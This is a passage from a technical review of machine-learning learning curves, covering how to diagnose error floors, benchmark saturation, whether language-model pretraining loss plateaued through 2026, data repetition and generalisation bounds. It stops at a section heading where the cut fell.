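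The starting values for the fit also mattered. On data reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper, a fit that started from the published coefficients ended close to them, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a different law that fitted the data better. Although Li and colleagues compared the model sizes implied by each law and not the floors, the floor is a coefficient in the same fit. Only 28 of the 51 papers they surveyed described how they fitted their curves, so readers often can't check whether a published floor depends on such choices.

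### Tests that separate the causes

Researchers can infer little about a learning curve's error floor from its shape, so they have to change something other than the amount of training data and see whether the error changes.

| Test | If the error falls | If the error stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger network | The original was too small, or its random starting weights added error | Capacity is probably not the cause |
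| Average several networks | Random differences between the networks added error | Such differences add little |
| Search again for good settings at the largest n | The old settings no longer suited the data | Settings are probably not the cause |
| Correct the labels | Wrong labels created part of the floor | The remaining mistakes have another cause |
| Add new kinds of examples | The old data were repetitive or too narrow | The cause is probably in the network, the inputs or the labels |
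| Add an input | The old inputs left the answer open | The new input contains nothing useful, or the network cannot use it |

A change that lowers the error is stronger evidence about the cause of a plateau than a change that doesn't. A larger network may do no better only because it needs different settings, so researchers should tune it before ruling out capacity as the cause. A plateau can also have two causes. If a network is too small and many of its test labels are wrong, fixing either problem alone may lower the error only slightly.

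Training error is the easiest thing to check because it requires no new training runs. If it is high and close to the test error, the network cannot fit even the examples it has seen. More examples of the same kind will help little, and the likely causes are too little capacity, poor training settings, noisy labels or missing inputs. If training error is near zero and test error is flat, the network has enough capacity to fit its examples, and the cause is more likely to be the data or random differences between networks.

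Missing inputs can produce either pattern, because a large network may memorise answers that it cannot work out. In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict air flow around objects inside various enclosures. Without information about conditions at the edges of the flow, such as where the air came in, one network had a relative error of about 11% on its training cases and 62% on new ones. With that information, the errors were about 7% and 18%. The same car produces different flows in different enclosures, so the network without this information had memorised individual cases.

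Ensembling shows how much of the floor comes from random starting weights, because averaging k networks trained on the same examples divides only the initialisation variance V by k. If E₁ is the average squared error of one network and E_k is that of the ensemble, then

V = (E₁ − E_k)·k/(k − 1)

With E₁ = 10 and E₅ = 8, V is 2.5, so an ensemble of any size would still have a squared error of at least 7.5. The test can also show whether a larger network helps because of its capacity or because it varies less from run to run. If averaging several small networks reduces the error as much, lower variance is the more likely explanation.

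To find out how much of a plateau comes from wrong test labels, several people can relabel a random sample of the test set. The sample has to include examples that the network apparently got right, because correcting only its apparent mistakes can lower the measured error but not raise it. If the error is 6% on the old labels and 3% on the new ones, about half of the error at the plateau came from the test labels. To measure the effect of wrong training labels, researchers can correct some of them, retrain the network and test it on the corrected test set.

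To test for repetitive data, researchers can train two networks on sets of equal size, one with extra examples from the old source and the other with extra examples from new places, people or objects. If only the second network improves, the extra examples from the old source added little new information.

Repeating a measurement shows how large its noise is. If each measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two measurements of the same thing has a variance of 2σ². Dividing the root-mean-square difference by √2 therefore gives σ. A perfect predictor tested on single measurements would have a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of σ.

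The squared RMSE is the sum of the squared noise and the square of the network's own error. If the RMSE is 0.50 and the noise is 0.15, the noise accounts for 9% of the squared error, and removing it would lower the RMSE only to 0.48. Repeated measurements don't reveal errors that they all share, for example when all the laboratories use the same faulty method.

### Solubility: a plateau well above the noise

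Solubility is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a given liquid, and chemists usually state it as a base-10 logarithm, log S. Many assumed that laboratories' measurements differ by 0.6 to 0.8 log units, a factor of four to six, and that the best models' errors were already close to this limit. *SC³* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used repeated measurements to test this assumption.

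Ramani and colleagues cleaned about 100,000 measurements and found 481 combinations of substance and solvent with at least two reliable, independent sources. These sources disagreed by only 0.106 log units on average, a factor of about 1.3. The older figure describes unusually large disagreements.

They then trained four models on 5% to 100% of their 61,403 training measurements and fitted a power law with a floor to each model's learning curve. One model combined many decision trees, and the others were neural networks with 310,000, 3 million and 9 million weights. For familiar solvents, the fitted floors were between 0.44 and 0.48. The noise in that test set, estimated from repeated entries, was 0.147.

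These floors come from only seven points per curve and may be inaccurate. Some fits on another test set were so poor that their floors mean little. The noise estimate may also be too low, because repeated entries often agree almost exactly. But even with the unreliable sources included, the root-mean-square disagreement between laboratories is 0.36, which is below the fitted floors, so measurement noise does not explain the plateau.

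The other tests rule out capacity as the cause of the plateau, since the networks with 3 and 9 million weights had slightly higher fitted error floors than the smallest one, but they leave two possible explanations. Changing the inputs made a clear difference. On a test with new substances, one tree-based method had an error of 0.59 with calculated chemical properties and 0.77 with a list of molecular fragments. Ramani and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by how they represent molecules, and that more data would not close the gap.

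The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the 61,403 measurements contain many near-repeats. They cover only 1,144 substances and 6,840 combinations of substance and solvent, with about nine measurements per combination, mostly at different temperatures. If the measurements were spread evenly across substances, a random 5% would already include about 94% of them. The larger training sets therefore mostly added new temperatures and solvents for substances that the smaller sets already included.

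An experiment in the same paper supports this reading. When the data included only the 25 °C value for each combination, the smallest network's error on familiar solvents fell from 0.74 to 0.50 as the training data grew from a quarter of the set to all of it. With all temperatures included, the same increase lowered the error only from 0.48 to 0.46. The curve therefore flattens when n is the number of measurements but is still falling steeply when n is the number of combinations.

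More varied data also helped. Ramani and colleagues first trained the network on about a million calculated energies for 11,029 substances and 284 solvents, and then on the solubility data. At 25 °C, its error on unfamiliar solvents was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for a network trained only on the solubility data. This could mean that the network learned a better representation or that the solubility data were too narrow. A learning curve plotted against the number of distinct substances would help distinguish these explanations.

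### Car aerodynamics: a floor bracketed from both sides

Sharpe and colleagues looked for the error floor on DrivAerML, a public set of detailed air-flow simulations for 500 variants of one car. They trained a network called Transolver on up to 400 cars to predict the pressure on a car's surface from its shape. They tested it on 48 others, measuring the error relative to the size of the pressures.

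At 400 cars, the results depended on what they increased:

- The error varied by only 2.6% between networks with 20 million and 354 million weights, less than the 3.5% spread between random seeds.
- Four times as much training computation lowered the error by about 4%.
- Doubling the number of cars from 200 to 400 lowered it by 12%, about the same as the previous doubling.

The network had almost stopped improving with size and training time, but its error had not reached a plateau with more training data. The lowest error was 0.0393, and a fitted power law with a floor gave an estimated limit of 0.0309 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.037). Sharpe and colleagues treat this limit as an upper estimate of the floor set by the data, because part of it may come from the network.

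Noise in the simulations gives a lower estimate of the floor. The air flow around a car fluctuates, and each stored pressure is an average over a few seconds. If the fluctuations have a relative size r and last for a typical time τ, an average over a time T has a random error of about r·√(2τ/T). With r = 0.156, τ = 0.014 seconds and T = 2.5 seconds, the error is 0.0165. Over all the simulations, the estimate was 0.017, with a range of 0.008 to 0.025 depending on τ. No network can predict this noise from the car's shape, so the floor probably lies between 0.017 and 0.031.

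The group also trained the network on a single car, and it reproduced that car's pressures with an error of 0.0086, far below the fitted floor. This rules out lack of fine detail as the main cause of the floor, but it does not test how well the network generalizes to new cars. Other network designs had nearly the same error at 400 cars, which is consistent with a limit set by the data.

The upper estimate is less certain because it depends on which formula is fitted. The evidence for a floor comes mostly from the curve's bend at 50 cars or fewer. For 100 or more cars, a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.18 fits better, with a typical error of 0.62% compared with 1.3%.

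More simulations could show whether the formula with a floor fits better than the one without. Starting from the best error at 400 cars, the formula with a floor predicts an error of about 0.036 at 800 cars and 0.034 at 1,600, while the formula without one predicts 0.035 and 0.031. The difference at 800 cars is hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds, but the difference at 1,600 is about 12%.

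### Saturated benchmarks

People also say that AI has plateaued when the best models get similar scores on a benchmark. That is not the same as a flat learning curve, because the models differ in size, design, training data and much else.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score. In that case, a new kind of model could separate the scores again.

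They measured saturation with the index

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)²/SE²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five are within the noise. Among 60 language benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed more of it. Because the true ceiling is rarely known, they used the best score as a stand-in. The index therefore cannot by itself separate saturation from stagnation.

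The index also depends on how the noise is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 400 questions and scores of 92% and 90%, this gives an index of 0.95, which they class as very high saturation. Using the full 400 gives 0.38, which is moderate. When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same class.

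A saturated benchmark can hide a learning curve that is still falling. Suppose ten times as much data halves a model's error from 4% to 2%, as a power law with β = 0.3 and no floor predicts. On a test with 200 questions, mistakes would drop from eight to four, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. The two models would look equal even though the error was still following the power law. A larger test set, harder questions or the test loss could show the difference.

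## Have the learning curves of large language models flattened?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and journalists argued over whether language models had stopped improving with more text. The dispute concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving tasks. A learning curve should plot the test loss of the base model, which has finished only pretraining.

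### The Chinchilla law and its floor

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They modelled the test loss as a floor plus one term for model size and one for data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and n is the number of training tokens. The largest model from that project, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937 for those values, so the floor of 1.69 makes up 87% of the loss.

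Taken literally, the floor is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. Some loss would remain because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several sensible ways, and more training text cannot reveal which one the writer chose. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to always guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69 ≈ 5.4). The estimate depends on the formula, and other formulas fitted to other runs have put the floor close to zero.

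The table shows what more text does for a model that stays at 70 billion weights.

| Training tokens n | Data term | Total loss | Loss removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 | 0.078 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 | 0.041 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.024 | 1.797 | 0.021 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.773 | |

Training on ten times as much text lowers the total loss by 4%, and each further tenfold increase lowers it by about half as much as the one before. The curve levels off at 1.773 instead of 1.69 because limiting the model to 70 billion weights adds 0.083 to the loss, which more text can't remove.

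### Where the claim of a wall came from

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. Running out of text in the future is a different problem from gains that have already shrunk.

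GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the first claim. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest model so far and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Many users barely noticed the improvement. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow calls GPT-4.5 a letdown after GPT-4 that raised the question of whether pretraining had reached a dead end. tmychow explains that the gain from pretraining alone was hard to see because OpenAI had released many improved models between the two, including its first reasoning models.

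OpenAI's staff had expected a modest gain from GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among them, records their convention that each whole version number stands for about 100 times more scale, so a half step stands for about 10 times. The Chinchilla law predicts a small improvement from such a step. Ten times the computation, split evenly between weights and tokens, would lower Chinchilla's loss by 3.7%, from 1.937 to 1.865. The staff also said that test loss was still scaling predictably, but outsiders had no loss figures to check this against.

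### The loss figures of late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use the loss of their base models as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI published the proposal on November 22, 2026, with a chart covering models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November.

The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the cross-entropy loss per token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the test text was held-out code. OpenAI's staff had already described the company's own codebase as their best held-out text, since it is not on the web and models cannot have trained on it.

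overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives three of the values below. The values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to guess among.

| Base model | Loss on held-out code | Equally likely tokens |
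|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |

All of these losses are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, which is possible because a floor depends on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens. Code is much more predictable than prose.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss on the chart barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra, and was lower still for the unreleased model. Pachocki describes the 2026 part of the curve as a steep acceleration and expects further new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

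The later drop in loss to 0.76 shows that the plateau of the 2023 to 2025 base models was above the irreducible error for that code. The irreducible error can be no higher than any loss a model has reached, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was removable.

The shape of the chart may be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 910, its loss per token is 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, a model with the same total loss scores about 0.96 per token. Without a correction for this, a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could look like no change.

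The mix of training text also affects the loss. A developer that puts more code into the mix should get a lower loss on held-out code, even if the model becomes no better at predicting novels or news. Raschka lists the share of code among the ordinary choices that still bring gains. Some of the drop in loss in 2026 could therefore come from a change in the mix, and losses on other kinds of text would show how much.

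### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026) shows it alongside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the loss falls over time in both. Because each company tests on its own code, readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

Anthropic's chart begins with the first Claude model of 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a sharp drop in loss for the November model. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that this model also scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, with 186.3 compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest generally available Claude model. The increase is about the same as that between two earlier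 releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Both companies' curves show pretraining loss still falling at the end of 2026. This is good evidence against a general plateau, because the companies build their models and choose their test code separately.

### Why a series of releases is not a learning curve

The horizontal axis of both charts is a date, not n. Companies change the amount and quality of the text, the size and design of the network, and the training method from one release to the next.

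Such a chart can be flat while the learning curve is steep. Suppose a method gives a loss of 0.60 + 0.31·n^(−0.3), with n in trillions of tokens, so that training on 10 trillion tokens gives a loss of 0.76. Suppose a better method then reaches any given loss with a quarter of the text. If the company uses this gain to train on less text, 2.5 trillion tokens, the new release also has a loss of 0.76. If it keeps using 10 trillion, the loss falls to 0.70. The chart shows progress only in the second case, although the data and the methods are equally good in both.

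Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI made a choice of the first kind. Several releases can also share one base model. The reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, 0.904, as one would expect if OpenAI had built it on the same pretraining run. When releases share a base model, their equal losses don't show what more training text would have done.

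The fall in loss in 2026 does not prove that adding text still works as before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many far fewer, as 机器之心 reports. People had generally assumed the number was higher. If loss fell without much more computation, better methods and better text probably account for much of the fall.

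Comparing models within one family is closer to an experiment. tmychow uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and came out within eight months, so their methods had little time to improve. But these models differ mainly in size, so comparing them tests scaling in general and only indirectly tests the effect of the amount of training data.

### How much of the progress came from better text

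Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of the things that change together, the recipe for building and training a model and the text it is trained on. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text from the same year. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, including pairs from different years.

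They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use test loss because the training sets differed, and a model tends to do better on text that resembles its own training set. They repeated runs with several seeds to reduce the noise in the scores.

At the largest budget tested, 10^19 operations, better text let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the computation, making training 12.0 times as efficient. Better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply fully, a model trained with the recipe and text of 2025 needs about 1/44 of the computation to match one trained with those of 2019.

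The 2019 training text was a collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages that improve a model most. The test errors of a 2019 model and a 2025 model therefore lie on two different learning curves, one for each source of text.

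The 12-fold figure may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han's budget was ten million times smaller than the 10^26 operations McCandlish mentions. They suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for useless material, and that a large model can take in a lot of poor text without harm. They also think that measuring efficiency understates the value of the work on recipes, because much of it went into making huge training runs possible, and a small-scale comparison can't measure that.

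### When the unique text runs out

Sutskever's second claim, about the supply of text, doesn't depend on any chart. A developer who has used all the suitable text can train on it again, and the model still learns something from passages it only partly absorbed the first time. After enough passes it memorises the text, and its training loss falls without a matching improvement on new text.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in 2023 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained models with up to 9 billion weights on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how much of that was repetition. With the total amount of training held fixed, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same test loss as text that was all new. Beyond that the value of each extra pass shrank towards zero. They described the result by giving repeated text an equivalent in new text. If a collection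 has U unique tokens and the model sees each one k times, the training is worth

U·(1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−(k−1)/15.4)))

tokens of new text. The worth can never exceed 16.4·U. The table combines this formula with the data exponent of 0.28 from the Chinchilla law.

| Passes k | Worth, in multiples of the unique text | Data term removed by repeating | Data term removed by k times as much new text |
|---|---|---|---|
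| 4 | 3.7 | 31% | 32% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 44% | 47% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 53% | 64% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 54% | 72% |

Repeating data can thus delay a data plateau by a factor of up to about 16, but it doesn't prevent one. A learning curve plotted against all tokens processed would keep improving for several passes and then flatten, while one plotted against unique tokens would not be affected.

The experiment also bears on the disagreement between Cagnetta's group and Liu and Gore about what sets the exponent. Four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, which fits better with Liu and Gore's view that the number of training steps matters most. The later decline fits the view of Cagnetta's group, so the amount of distinct text eventually becomes the limit.

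Stricter filtering leaves less text, so training must repeat it more, which reduces the benefit of filtering. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best 5 trillion. Matching the computation of one pass over the full collection then takes 20 passes, which by the formula are worth about 60 trillion tokens of new text. Filtering this strictly helps only if a token of the selected text improves the model at least 1.7 times as much as an average one. Patel and Han draw on experiments in which dozens of passes over heavily filtered text gave worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

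Current practice makes text even scarcer. Patel and Han write that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as the Chinchilla law recommends. Developers accept the extra training cost because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model with 70 billion weights, 100 times the recommended amount is 140 trillion tokens. According to the first table, a further tenfold increase would reduce its loss by only 0.021. Such a model is on a plateau because of its size, and the remedy would be to add weights.

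Developers also train on text written by other models, and nobody outside the companies knows how far this extends the supply. Patel and Han did not test this approach, and they say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail. If it does, the main source of past gains would run out, because the internet is not growing fast enough to make up for it. The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this source had not run out by late 2026.

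### Better models at the same loss

Language models could have kept improving even if the loss curve had been truly flat. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect gains from that stage. Anthropic compared the losses in OpenAI's chart with scores on its capability index, and oaoage gives the results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
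|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored lower, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also lacked that training. Among models with similar later training, the one with the lower loss still scored higher.

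Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared. While benchmark progress was faster, the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress models with downloadable weights can make without any fall in loss. Among reasoning models built on base models of equal loss, scores on Epoch's index rose an estimated 52% as fast as among the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. It may not hold for the leading companies' closed models, and Ivanov is unsure that it would hold if developers could no longer lower the loss and had to rely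 on later training alone.

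## What do learning curves show about generalisation?

A falling learning curve shows that networks trained on more data do better on examples they have never seen, which is what researchers mean by generalisation. Classical statistics gives little reason to expect this from networks large enough to memorise their whole training set.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how easily networks memorise. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten categories chosen at random, then trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. The table compares these networks with the same designs trained on the real labels. None of the networks used weight decay or altered copies of the images in training.

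| Network | Weights | Test error, real labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 14% | 0% | 90% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 24% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Multilayer perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 48% | 0% | 90% |

Networks trained on random labels learned them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

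A network can memorise its training data with few weights. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of inputs per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights.

Regularisation techniques such as weight decay do not explain why the networks did well on the real labels. Inception's test error was 14% without weight decay or altered training images, and 11% with both. It also fitted the random labels even with weight decay.

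Zhang and colleagues used training sets of one size, but their result extends to the whole learning curve. Random labels carry no information about the images, so any network trained on them misclassifies about 90% of new images, whether it trained on 500 images or 50 million. Its learning curve stays flat at chance, whereas the same network's curve falls when it trains on the real labels.

The curves for true and random labels use the same network, images and optimiser, and training error is close to zero on both as long as the network can fit its examples. Only the relation between labels and images differs, so capacity alone can't explain why test error falls with more data when the labels are true. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached chance.

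The network's design also affects generalisation. Inception and the perceptron have about the same number of weights and both fitted the real training labels perfectly, but the perceptron made more than three times as many errors on new images. A falling curve therefore reflects how well the network and its training suit the data.

### Why a theory has to get the slope right

The standard theoretical approach puts an upper limit, called a bound, on the test error. The simplest version works as follows:

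1. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of new examples fits n random examples perfectly with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). With ε = 5% and n = 200, the probability is about 0.00004.
2. If the network can compute M different functions, the chance that any function with an error above ε fits all n examples is at most M·e^(−εn).
3. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the examples has a test error of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n.

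With a million functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 1%, the test error is at most 1.8%. But a network that can fit every possible two-class labelling of n examples can compute at least 2^n functions, so ln M is at least 0.69n. The bound then stays above 69% however large n becomes, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

This argument covers all the functions the network could compute, an approach called uniform convergence. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why noisy labels create a further difficulty. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, any predictor is wrong on at least 10% of new examples. A network that fits its training set perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error is at least 10 points, however large the training set is. Therefore, no theory can account for such a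 network by showing that the gap shrinks to zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that a useful generalisation bound must depend on something besides the architecture, such as the size of the weights or the geometry of the data. Many bounds do, and learning curves are a good way to test them.

A generalisation bound that is ten times too high at every training set size n still correctly predicts how much more data would halve the error, because it is parallel to the measured curve on log-log axes. A bound with the wrong slope gets this wrong, and no constant factor can correct it. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) includes the correct change with n among seven requirements for a theory of generalisation. Older bounds usually fall as 1/√n or 1/n regardless of the data, so they can't produce the range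 of exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured.

### Bounds that rise while the error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how several newer bounds on generalisation error change with the amount of training data. These bounds replace the number of possible functions with measures of the trained weights, such as how far the weights moved from their starting values. The reasoning is that training reaches only a small part of the functions a network could compute, and that this part should be smaller when the weights move less.

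They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST's handwritten digits, using one image per step. They stopped training when the score of the right digit exceeded every other score by at least 10 for 99% of the images. Using the same stopping rule for every training set size made the networks comparable.

| Quantity | Change with n | Effect of ten times as much data |
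|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls to 37% |
| Distance the weights moved | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times as large |
| Product of the layers' largest stretching factors | about n | about 10 times as large |
| Bounds on the test error | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times as large |

The bounds have √n in the denominator, where n is the number of training examples, but the product of weight measures in the numerator grew faster than √n. The bounds therefore increased as the training set of digits grew, which, taken at face value, implies that more data makes a network worse.

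An older bound, based only on the size of the network, does fall with n, in proportion to depth times width divided by √n. For this network, ignoring constant factors, it is 5,120/√n, which drops below 100% error only after 26 million images, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

The newer bounds behaved better when Nagarajan and Kolter used larger batches. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite 2020 experiments by Dziugaite and co-workers in which other measures of the weights followed the error well as the amount of training data changed. So the rising bounds do not rule out every theory based on weights.

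Nagarajan and Kolter constructed three learning problems, one for a linear classifier and two for wide networks, in which gradient descent finds functions with a very small test error ε. They proved that even when uniform convergence is applied only to the functions gradient descent actually finds, the best bound it can give on the gap between training and test error is at least 1 − ε, which is almost 100%.

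Uniform convergence can fail because a trained function can be right almost everywhere and still be wrong in many tiny regions near its training examples. Together these regions contain only a fraction ε of new examples, so the function's test error is ε. But for each trained function, there is another possible training set that lies entirely inside its wrong regions, where its error is 100%. This gap violates uniform convergence, which requires the two errors to be close for every function on nearly every training set. The violation occurs even though no network trained on that other set would make those mistakes. The proof covers constructed problems and training without explicit penalties, so uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay.

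### The chance that a random network fits the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a bound that takes account of both the network and the labels. It extends the simple bound above by giving each function f its own probability P(f), chosen before looking at the data, with the probabilities adding up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all n examples then has a test error of at most (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/n, so functions with a higher probability get a lower bound.

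A network supplies such probabilities itself. If its weights are random, it computes some function, and P(f) is the chance that this function is f. Let P(S) be the combined probability of all the functions that fit the training set S. In other words, it is the chance that a network with random weights, before any training, gets every training example right. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)]/(n − 1)

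ε is the test error of a function drawn at random, in proportion to its probability, from those that fit the training data. δ and γ are the small accepted chances of an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw, respectively. The theorem covers problems with two classes and noise-free labels. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and δ and γ are both 1%. The last three terms in the brackets then add up to only 18, so the bound depends almost entirely on P(S). Coin flips would label every example correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010). If a random network is no more likely to do so, the bound on the test error is 50%, the same as guessing. If a random network fits the labels with probability 10^(−434), the bound is 9.7%.

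For random labels, no choice of probabilities can do better than coin flips on average. The bound therefore stays at about 50% or higher for every n, which matches the flat learning curve. For real labels, the bound can fall because random networks produce labellings like the real ones far more often than coin flips do.

The formula also explains why the bound should have the same slope as the learning curve. Take all the random networks that fit n examples and add one more example. On average, a fraction ε(n) of them get it wrong, so P(S) shrinks by that fraction and ln(1/P(S)) grows by about ε(n). After n examples, ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the errors at every smaller training-set size. If the error is b·n^(−β) with β below 1, this sum is about b·n^(1−β)/(1 − β), and dividing by n gives

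bound ≈ b·n^(−β)/(1 − β)

The bound has the same exponent as the error and is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − β), or 1.43 for β = 0.3. The factor may differ if the networks' errors vary a lot between examples, but the exponent stays the same.

This derivation assumes a power law without explaining why there is one. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested whether P(S), which depends only on the training set and the network's design, gives the slope measured when trained networks classify new images. They trained 19 architectures on five image datasets, each reduced to two classes, until every network reached zero training error.

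The exponents clustered by dataset, and those computed from the bound rose and fell with the measured ones. On two of the datasets, the simple fully connected network had an exponent unlike those of the other architectures, and the bound reproduced this difference. The bound also ranked architectures fairly well. For one dataset, it correctly put networks that average neighbouring values below those that keep the largest value, and both below networks that do neither.

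The exponents computed directly from the bound did not exactly match the measured values, probably because of approximations in estimating P(S). A probability of 10^(−434) is too small to estimate by sampling random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis made the estimate possible by treating each network as infinitely wide. Their method therefore can't show the effect of width. It also ignores the optimiser, and its computation grows as n³, which limits it to about 100,000 examples.

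### Does training matter, or only the network's design?

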